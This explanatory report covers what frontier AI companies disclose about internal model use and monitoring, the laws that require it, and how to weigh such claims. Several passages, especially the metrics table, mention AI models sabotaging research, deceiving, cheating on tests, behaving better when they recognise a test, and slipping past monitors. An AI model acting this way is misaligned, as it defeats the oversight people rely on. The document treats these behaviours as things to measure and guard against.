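# What company disclosures can show about internal AI practices, and how to check them against outside research

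## What AI companies publish about their internal practices

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI models, and most of what the public knows about how they do it comes from the companies themselves. A disclosure is information a company publishes or files about itself, by choice or because a law requires it. An internal practice is something the company does out of public view, such as testing or monitoring a model, using it in the company's own research, or choosing its training data.

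In 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the line as an example of what developers already volunteer. If it is true, many Anthropic employees worked with the model before it was finished. But readers cannot tell from this statement whether "widely" means fifty people or two thousand, when the later stages began, whether the model was writing training code or editing meeting notes, or whether anybody checked its work.

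*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had the model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. This information probably came from Anthropic, so it adds a missing detail to the company's account but doesn't corroborate it. Corroboration would require evidence that didn't come from Anthropic and that could have contradicted its account.

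### The main kinds of disclosure

The fullest public document is usually the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer's staff write it for researchers, customers, journalists and officials. Outsiders can check part of it. Charnock and colleagues note that developers now routinely report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks for AI research and software engineering. Once a model is on sale, an outside group can run similar tests itself, though they are expensive and hard to run reliably. Outsiders cannot rerun the company's account of how its own engineers used the model. A false statement about catastrophic risk in a system card can cost a large developer up to $1 million under *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the most powerful models.

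A safety framework is a more general document in which a company sets out which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. Its likely readers are regulators and safety researchers. It is good evidence of the company's policy but weak evidence that staff follow it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and the state can sue if they don't. They must also describe their approach to using third parties to assess risk, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

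Risk reports are more detailed. In them, a company argues, with evidence, that the danger from a given model, or from its own staff's use of that model, is low enough to carry on. Safety teams write them for regulators, outside reviewers and members of the public willing to read a long technical argument. How well outsiders can check a report depends on their access to internal information. For its Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, some of its existing internal documents and answered its questions, which is more access than reviewers of most disclosures get. A false claim about catastrophic risk carries the same California penalty in a risk report as in a system card.

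Threat reports describe how customers misused a company's models and how the company stopped them, mainly so that governments, security teams and rival developers can spot the same misuse. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes Anthropic's report of September 2026, whose cases included a surveillance system in Mali monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards and guidance software for weapons in Yemen. Such cases show that a company monitors how its models are used, because it has to do so to find them. They can't show what share of real cases the company detects and reports. The evidence is in the company's own logs, which no outsider routinely audits, and a company that exaggerates mostly risks its reputation.

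Companies that sell securities to the public in the United States also file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Executives and lawyers write these reports for investors. Outside auditors examine the accounts but do not audit the narrative about products and risks. False statements can be expensive, since both the SEC and shareholders can sue over them. The test for including information is whether it is "material". Allison-Hope and Wallace explain that information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers, and they doubt that benchmark results mean much to investors. The reports may therefore contain very little about how a company tests its models, even though they carry some of the heaviest liability of any company disclosure.

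Some companies survey their employees about how much AI helps them and publish the answer, often as a line in a longer document. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview gave its staff a mean productivity uplift of four times. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise either a worker's speed or the value of the work, and a reader can't tell from that figure alone which one the employees meant. Outsiders can't repeat the survey with the same employees. It's also hard to name a specific penalty for publishing a wrong number, unless it appears in a securities filing or bears on catastrophic risk.

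Companies also produce fact sheets for buyers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model. The closest to a standard fact sheet is the form in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, which commits companies that sign it to keep model documentation up to date. According to The Decoder, the form covers architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy use. A buyer finds out fairly quickly if a model does not perform as described, but it has to take the account of the training data on trust. That trust is backed by whatever its contract provides and by the EU regulator's power to demand documents and fine a company for misleading answers.

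### What the law requires as of December 2026

Three sets of rules matter most for internal practices. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later, and the governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to align it with California's law. In the EU, companies may sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that they meet the binding AI Act.

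| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; the AI Act behind it is binding |
| What the public gets | Safety framework; transparency report when a model is released | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What the regulator gets on internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Full Model Report, including how the company has used the model |
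| When the regulator gets it | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule the regulator agrees to | By market release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
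| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws cover "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Many internal practices, such as where a company gets its training data, mostly fall outside this definition.

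The public disclosures that SB 53 requires are limited. Part of the transparency report is basic product information, such as the release date, languages, and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they describe what kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. According to a California Assembly committee analysis written while the bill was pending, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

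The quarterly summaries are the part that deals directly with internal use, but the public never sees them. Companies send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the state exempted them from its public records law. The statute requires a company to summarise "any assessment" it has made of the risk from internal use, but doesn't specify what the summary must contain or what form it must take. From 1 January 2027 the office will publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on safety incidents, but it has no duty to publish anything drawn from the summaries.

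New York's law is close to a copy of California's, with some differences that favour the regulator. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company that wants to report less often than quarterly needs the agreement of an office in the Department of Financial Services, whereas in California it only has to give written notice of a reasonable schedule. The New York office can also write new rules, including further publication requirements. Nothing has been published under the law yet. Registration has opened with a deadline of 1 January, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

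The most direct question about internal use is in Measure 7.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which has companies describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The description goes into a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. The office receives the report without redactions unless a national security law requires them, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. AI Office staff may therefore be able to read a company's own account of how its model helped to build the next one. The public gets at most a summary, with commercially sensitive material removed.

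Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act some other way. The Commission's powers to demand information and recall models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

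Both American laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban covers any such statement, including one in a blog post or an interview, not only those in the required documents. It would usually not cover a boast about staff productivity. A sizeable exception protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, and in California $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, which may limit how much credibility the threat of a fine adds to a company's statements.

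These rules may change soon. Illinois has enacted its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and California released next steps towards mandatory safety standards in November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A draft federal bill would instead override state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it yet, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

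### Why internal deployment is the hardest practice to see

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Some researchers reserve the term for models that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues rightly reject that definition because it excludes internal uses of a model that is also on sale, such as generating training data or maintaining the code that trains its successor. They instead count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged" work, meaning tasks that materially shape the company's research, development or infrastructure. Two companies could report different amounts of internal deployment simply because they define it differently.

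Claims about unreleased models are hard to check because outsiders can't access the models and may not even know they exist. When a company releases a model, thousands of people can test it. If the company claims in the system card that the model refuses to help with some dangerous task, someone will probably try to prove otherwise within a day.

The law mostly leaves this gap open, because the duties to publish start at release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. If a company finished training a model in January, used it to write research code all year and never released it, California would require no transparency report on that model. The company's published framework would describe in general terms how it manages risk from internal use, and the Office of Emergency Services would receive its confidential summaries. In Europe, the model would not need its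 own Model Report, which is due when a model goes on the market. The report on an older model might mention it, because signatories must outline how they plan to develop the older model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. A member of the public could read every required publication that year without learning that the unreleased model existed.

Releasing a model doesn't fully solve the problem either. Outsiders can then test the model, but they still can't see who uses it inside the company, for what, and with what oversight. Charnock and colleagues list questions they think a developer should answer: how long the model typically runs without a human steering it, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, whether anyone has deliberately tried to get the model past its monitors, and how many employees have access. Testing the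 public version can't answer these questions, though researchers who score companies on transparency can at least count how many go unanswered.

Companies have reasons to leave out details of their internal AI use. Those details could show competitors how a developer organises its research, news of a sudden shift of computing power towards internal work might push rivals to race, and a precise account of the safeguards would help anyone trying to get around them. Charnock and colleagues concede that admitting to high autonomy or thin human oversight could also attract scrutiny, and that no reporting format fully removes that worry. They propose giving the public high-level summaries and sending the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. Maheshwari and colleagues likewise intend their indicators of insider threats mainly for regulators. This seems a sensible way to protect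 secrets, but the public would often get only another sentence like the one about Mythos Preview.

More officials may eventually read the confidential reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share them through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Besides officials and reviewers whom a company chooses to let in, only employees can see internal deployment. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. The protected group is poorly defined, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, and the company has no duty to tell the Office of Emergency Services about such a danger. Employees' reports are also exempt from the public records law, but from January 2027 the attorney general will publish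 an annual summary that combines the cases and leaves out names.

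## Turning a company's statement into a claim that can be checked

Before checking whether a vague company statement is true, a reader has to work out what it commits the company to. Suppose an AI company writes, "We monitor internal use of our models." This example is invented, but companies publish many statements like it, and it is hard to think of a discovery that would prove it false. If a journalist learned that the company logs every session but nobody reads the logs, the company could reply that logging is monitoring. If an employee revealed that one research team was exempt, the company could reply that it never claimed to monitor all use.

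### Practice, scope, unit and test

The first step is to identify which specific practice the company means. "Monitoring" could mean keeping logs, running a program that flags suspicious sessions, having a person read the flagged ones, or stopping the model before it acts. These differ a lot in cost and in what they catch.

The next step is to establish which models, staff and dates the statement covers. A company's internal models include unreleased ones and early versions that may exist for only a few days. "Staff" may exclude contractors, and "use" may exclude automated agents that start tasks on their own. Dates matter because a company could have begun monitoring only a week before it published the statement.

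If the statement contains a number, the reader needs its unit and its denominator. For example, a company might have 10,000 model sessions in a month. In 9,900 of them, an employee chats with the model, and the model takes about ten actions per session. In the other 100, the model works alone for days and takes 1,000 actions per session. A monitor that covers every chat and none of the long runs covers 99% of sessions but slightly less than half of the model's actions. Both figures would be accurate, and a company would naturally prefer to publish the 99%.

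Finally, the reader should write down a finding that would disprove the claim, and who could make that finding. If no finding could disprove it, the company's statement contains almost no information.

Often the company hasn't supplied these details. Filling them in with a guess, even a reasonable one, makes the guess part of what the reader thinks the company said. It's safer to write "unspecified" and treat the statement as the weakest claim that fits its words. The missing details can also serve as a list of questions to send to the company.

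### Four claims inside one sentence

Even a precise statement about a safeguard can combine four separate claims: that a policy exists, that staff follow it, that they follow it throughout the company, and that it works. Here is the monitoring sentence rewritten as each claim, with invented details.

| Claim | Rewritten so that someone could check it | What would show it false | Does "we monitor internal use" support it? |
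|---|---|---|---|
| The policy exists | On 1 July 2026 a written rule required an automated monitor to read every session with an unreleased model and pass suspicious ones to a person | The company has no such rule, or wrote it later | Partly. It suggests some arrangement, written or not |
| Staff follow it | From July to September 2026 the monitor read sessions and people reviewed those it flagged | Logs that contain flags but no reviews | Only in the weak sense that some monitoring happens |
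| Staff follow it throughout | In those months the monitor read every session by every team, contractor and automated agent | One unmonitored session | No |
| It works | The monitor flagged at least 90% of the sabotage attempts that testers staged in those months | A lower score in the same test | No |

Each claim needs its own evidence, and a published safety framework supports only the first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored these frameworks, gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Because the researchers scored the frameworks at face value, they warn that they may have overrated companies that promise a lot and do little, and underrated companies that have good practices but document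 little.

One exception is enough to refute the claim that staff always follow a policy. Confirming it is very hard, because someone would have to compare the monitoring logs with a complete list of models and sessions, and usually only the company has that list.

Whether a safeguard works is a separate question from whether it is running, because a monitor can run on every session and still miss things. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An honest statement that the systems existed and were running wouldn't have revealed those vulnerabilities.

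### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The largest attempt to turn real promises into claims that can be checked covers eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find faults (red-teaming), to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do.

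In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and then wrote criteria for a "yes". To get a "yes" for "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that it gives the team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, which only Google and Inflection did.

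The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. Evaluators had similar trouble in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), where three of them read six companies' policies on reporting users to the authorities. They agreed on whether the danger must be imminent for all six companies, but on whether the company limits how much information it hands over for only three.

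The average score in the White House study was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. These scores reflect the public record from almost two years ago, so they are a poor guide to what the companies do now.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, for which the paper gives two averages, 17% and 22.9%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which the table of scores credits with all three indicators on weight security but the text lists among the companies with none. Counting Palantir's three points gives 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, and removing them gives 8 out of 48, or 17%. The average is low either way, but Palantir's own score remains unclear.

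A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence of a practice. The company may not follow the practice, may follow it without disclosing it, may have described it on a page the researchers didn't find, or may have described it too vaguely to count. Wang and colleagues note that Adobe red-teams Firefly, its image generator, but they gave the company a zero for internal red-teaming because they couldn't tell which risks the testing covers. *Silent Updates* (2026), another scorecard of AI companies' disclosures, similarly warns that a low score shows a lack of public evidence, not misconduct.

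A zero should count more against a company that promised to publish the information. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish. If a company promised to publish its safety evaluations and a careful search finds none, it has probably broken the promise. Eleven of the 16 companies got a zero on that indicator. No company promised to describe a programme for catching insider threats, and a company might have a good security reason not to, so we can infer much less from a zero there.

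A "yes" can mislead too. The commitment on watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images scored highest, at 92%, but many companies got full marks because they make no models that generate either. Meta got its point for protecting children through partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to give credit for constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted those steps. In terms of the four claims, a "yes" usually means that the company has published evidence of doing something, but rarely shows that the company does it throughout or that it works.

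Some companies had already declared their commitments fulfilled, but Wang and colleagues didn't always agree when they scored them. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but the scorers gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a scheme that pays outsiders to report security flaws, but didn't specify that it covers the company's AI systems. The companies' statements may both be accurate, because the commitments never defined what would count as meeting them and each company could decide for itself.

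### Three gaps in data transparency rules

Laws could fix this by specifying what companies must publish, but they can require the wrong information. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied rules that make developers describe their training data and found three gaps between the rules' aims and their likely results.

Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the gap between a rule's goal and the information it requires. California's AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. That summary doesn't help someone find out whether a model was trained on their blog. They would need to submit the text and get a yes or no, which no current policy requires companies to offer, according to Shen and colleagues. Someone checking whether the data represent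 the population fairly would need a large random sample, or the whole dataset.

Disclosure rules can require more than anyone enforces. AB 2013, for example, names no agency to enforce it. It would most likely be enforced through a general consumer-protection statute with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while an honest disclosure could expose the company to a much larger copyright claim. Checking whether a disclosure is accurate is even harder. A model may have memorised a text without ever repeating it, and it may produce a passage word for word that was not in its training data, so tests of the finished model often can't establish what it was trained on. Such tests can't show at all whether people consented to the use of their data or how much the workers who labelled it earned.

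Supporters of these rules compare them to nutrition labels, and Shen and colleagues see those labels as a warning. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products were mislabeled for vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling.

The impact gap is the gap between accurate disclosure and any change in how companies behave. Customers can't punish a company for its training data if every rival also trains on most of the internet. Companies may also comply in useless ways, for example by listing thousands of sources in no order or by writing "publicly available online content". The specification gap matters most to a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true, because if a rule requires the wrong disclosure, the reader won't learn the answer even when the rule is perfectly enforced.

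### What vendors wrote when a form asked them directly

A standard form may not solve the problem of vague statements. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has a form for companies that want to sell them AI systems, with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and oversight. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

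The vendors described their products' purposes well, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on intended use and its limits. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of them named a measure that the vendor could have reported. None of the reported results came from a publicly available dataset, so outsiders could not repeat the tests.

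One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The buyer doesn't know whether that means 450 correct answers out of 500 or nine out of ten, who wrote the questions, or who decided which answers were correct. Another vendor wrote that it manages algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". "Mandatory" describes the policy, but it doesn't show that reviewers look at every output or that they notice bias when they do.

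The interviews help explain the answers. The coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable registry, and vendors treated them partly as advertising. They also worried that competitors could get their answers through public records requests. Some didn't know the answers because they had built their product on another company's model. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use the form to start a conversation and shouldn't certify a product's quality based on it.

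None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees, so the results may not apply directly to OpenAI or Google. A company that trains its own models can't claim not to know its training data. But it has at least as much reason to protect trade secrets, and an open text box would also let it answer a slightly different question.

### Questions that are specific enough

Better questions can reduce that freedom. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 about internal deployment, grouped under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They ask about autonomy, human review and access, and also which tasks the models perform, which uses the company forbids, how the models' abilities differ from those of public models, and how the internal models score on tests for misaligned behaviour.

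The most carefully worded question is what share of the company's internal computing for running models went to internally deployed ones, on average, over the month before publication. The company can answer in computing operations, hours of chip time, or tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). This wording fixes the dates and the denominator. It would be better with only one unit, because a large model uses far more computing per token than a small one, so a company could pick the unit that gave the best-looking figure.

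Recognising that companies may not answer all 15, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities:

- which concerning behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards it has for internal models
- what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what methods

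They chose these questions partly because answering them would place little burden on companies, and this limits what the answers can show. Only the question about human review calls for a number. A company could answer the ones about monitoring and safeguards by describing its policies, without revealing whether staff follow them. The number can also mislead. A one-line fix and a new training method might each count as one change, so a company could review 95% of changes and miss the few that matter.

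*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee that research.

| Metric | What the company would report | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Scores on tests of coding, experiments and choosing ideas | Real research has vaguer goals and longer projects |
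| Comparison with people | Results for AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | The gap depends on how skilled the people are |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Staged attempts may not resemble real ones |
| Misalignment tests | How often a model cheats, deceives or sabotages in tests | Models may recognise the test and behave better |
| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed score | AI may not have caused the improvement |
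| Staff survey | Self-reported use and productivity gains, by task | Staff may misjudge their own gains |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Staff judgements of AI's part in, say, launching a training run | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Researchers' time | Share of working time on each activity, from tracking software | Time spent is a poor guide to output |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Share of outputs with defects, by severity and level of review | Companies may define a defect differently |
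| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to undermine research | Undetected attempts go uncounted |
| Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and spread of performance, by team | Hiring changes for many other reasons |
| Use of computing | Split between training, experiments, internal use and customers | Companies may sort the same work differently |
| Computing's share of research spending | Computing costs divided by all research spending | Chip prices also move it |
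| Permission lists | What AI may do, and who must approve it | Practice may differ from the list |

Several of these support different claims about the same safeguard. A permission list shows that a policy exists, but Chan and colleagues caution that managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without really looking at them. The defect count comes closer to showing whether human review works, because it compares outputs that got different levels of review.

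The metrics are more useful together. Suppose a company reports 12 subversion incidents in a year. That number is ambiguous on its own, because a company with worse monitoring would report fewer. If the company's oversight caught 60% of staged attempts, 12 detected incidents would suggest about 20 real ones, assuming real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones. They may well be harder to catch, in which case 20 is too low.

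Wording matters even in a simple staff survey. Chan and colleagues suggest asking separately about percentage speed-up, hours saved per week and whether AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher. A company could easily combine these into one figure for "productivity uplift".

Some of this data would be easy to collect. Companies already track headcount and spending for their own accounts, whereas detecting subversion takes new software and a lot of engineering. The more revealing figures tend to be more sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Companies would still gather most of the numbers themselves, and a company that feared government intervention might understate how much it had automated. As a partial remedy, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations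 to collect some of the data, such as the staff surveys, using the same protocol at every company.

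## How much weight a company's own statement deserves

Even when a company's claim is as precise as "an automated monitor read every internal session in September", a reader still has to decide how far to believe it. That depends mostly on how likely the company would have been to publish the claim if it were false.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the evidence is the fact that the company made the statement. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, is simplest in terms of odds:

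odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader initially thinks a company's statement is 50% likely to be true, which is odds of 1 to 1. The company would make the statement 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because it sounds good and nobody is likely to check. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the reader's belief rises only to 60%.

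If the same sentence appears in a document that could get the company sued, and this cuts the second figure to 10%, the ratio becomes 90/10, or 9. The odds are then 9 to 1, and belief rises to 90%.

Liability may also make lawyers delete true statements. If liability cut the first figure to 45% and the second to 5%, the ratio would still be 9. If it cut them to 45% and 30%, the ratio would be back at 1.5, and the threat of a lawsuit would not have made the statement any stronger as evidence. The conclusion also depends on how likely the reader thought the claim was beforehand. A reader who started at 20% would end at about 27% with a ratio of 1.5 and about 69% with a ratio of 9.

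Nobody has measured these inputs, so they are judgments, and two sensible readers could easily set the second at 30% and 60% for the same blog post. If both readers set the first at 90% and start from even odds, they end up at 75% and 60%, which shows how much their disagreement matters. Ratios from several sources can be multiplied only if the sources are independent.

### What moves the ratio

The second figure is higher when the company gains more from being believed. A claim that a new model is safe to sell can bring in a lot of revenue, while a company usually has little to gain from lying about which team wrote the tests.

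A company's statement deserves less weight when the expected penalty for lying, which is the chance of being caught times the penalty, is smaller. California's fine for a false statement about catastrophic risk is at most $1 million, so if the state had a 5% chance of proving a given falsehood, the expected fine would be at most $50,000. The damage to the company's reputation could be much larger. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that companies currently "do the homework and grade the homework". The article argues for raising the chance of exposure through whistleblower protections or outside audits.

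A precise company statement deserves more weight than a vague one because other people can more easily contradict it. A former employee can dispute a claim that the company monitored "every session in September" but would struggle to dispute a claim of "extensive monitoring". Precision helps less when only the company can see the records behind the claim.

A statement's reliability also depends on how well the company knows its own practices. A company that is wrong about them will make false statements without meaning to deceive anyone, and penalties for lying won't prevent that.

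### Cheap talk and costly statements

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In the most informative outcome, the receiver does better the more similar the two sides' preferences are.

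A version of their best-known example shows why. Suppose a company knows what share of internal sessions its monitor reads, while readers consider every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. Readers want to estimate the share correctly, but the company wants their estimate to be ten percentage points too high. If readers took exact figures at face value, a company at 50% would report 60%. Readers would know this, so the company can't credibly report an exact figure.

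Two vague messages, "low" and "high", can be credible if the line between them is at 30%. Readers guess the middle of whichever range they are told, which is 15% for "low" and 65% for "high". A company at exactly 30% would like readers to believe 40%, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no preference between the messages. Companies below 30% do better by sending "low", and companies above 30% do better by sending "high", so neither group has a reason to lie.

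With a bias of ten points, the sender can credibly use at most two different messages, and with a bias of two points, at most five. At 25 points or more, readers learn nothing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If both sides want exactly the same thing, the sender can reveal everything, but if their interests are directly opposed, the result is no better than "babbling", in which the message carries no information.

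This may partly explain why companies publish so many vague statements, though lawyers and trade secrets would produce vagueness too. The model also assumes that readers know how biased the company is, and in practice they have to guess.

The other extreme is a statement that the receiver can verify. The sender can then withhold information but can't lie, which makes silence informative. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places most real communication in between, because senders can misreport but usually have some reason not to. An audit may expose it, falsifying records takes work, and many people dislike lying. In his model, senders still exaggerate, and receivers discount what they hear. A sender that didn't exaggerate would therefore seem worse than it is.

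Kartik also found that as the penalty for lying grows, senders exaggerate less and their messages approach the truth. However large the penalty, though, senders at the top of the scale still bunch together on the highest messages. For AI companies, this suggests giving little weight to a phrase like "industry-leading safeguards", because companies with rather different safeguards would all use it.

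### A blog post, a system card and a prospectus

A company can make the same claim in a blog post, a system card or a prospectus, the document it gives investors when it sells shares. The entries below are rough judgments about a typical large AI company in the United States.

| | Blog post | System card | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from being believed | Publicity, recruits, influence on policy | Confidence in a new model among customers and officials | Investors' money |
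| Chance of being caught | Low for internal practices | High for a released model's behaviour, low for internal practices | Higher, because lawsuits can force out internal documents |
| Penalty | Mostly reputation, plus California's fine if the subject is catastrophic risk | The same | Damages to investors and action by the SEC |
| Company's own knowledge | Depends on which team wrote it | Good for tests that its authors ran | Executives and lawyers rely on what staff tell them |
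| Precision | Whatever the company likes | Often exact on test scores | Exact on finances, often hypothetical on risks |

Anthropic filed for its share offering in October 2026. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue a company over a material misstatement in such a filing without having to show that it meant to deceive them. No rule nearly this strict applies to a blog post. But an official has not necessarily checked the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

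Liability also affects some statements much more than others. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, against 38 out of more than 250 pages for SpaceX. A company may be sued for leaving out a risk that later materialises, but will probably face nothing for listing one that never does. Including a warning therefore carries little legal risk, even in a prospectus, and liability adds little weight to Anthropic's statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds more to reassurances, because investors who relied on a false one could claim damages.

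Readers disagreed about how alarming the filing was. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) said that Anthropic was playing the danger down because it wanted to sound like a normal business. He thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated aligning its models as a mostly routine problem. Both could be right, since Nolan was comparing the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz was reading it as someone already familiar with Anthropic.

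A prospectus is also written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about risks to everyone else. Because a company faces heavy liability for false statements in a prospectus, it is a good source on the company's finances, but a system card may still be better on how a model behaves.

### What an admission proves

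A company's statement deserves more weight when it damages the company. American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that were so harmful to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. A company has little to gain from a false confession, so the probability that it would make such a statement if it were false, which is the second figure in the likelihood ratio, is close to zero.

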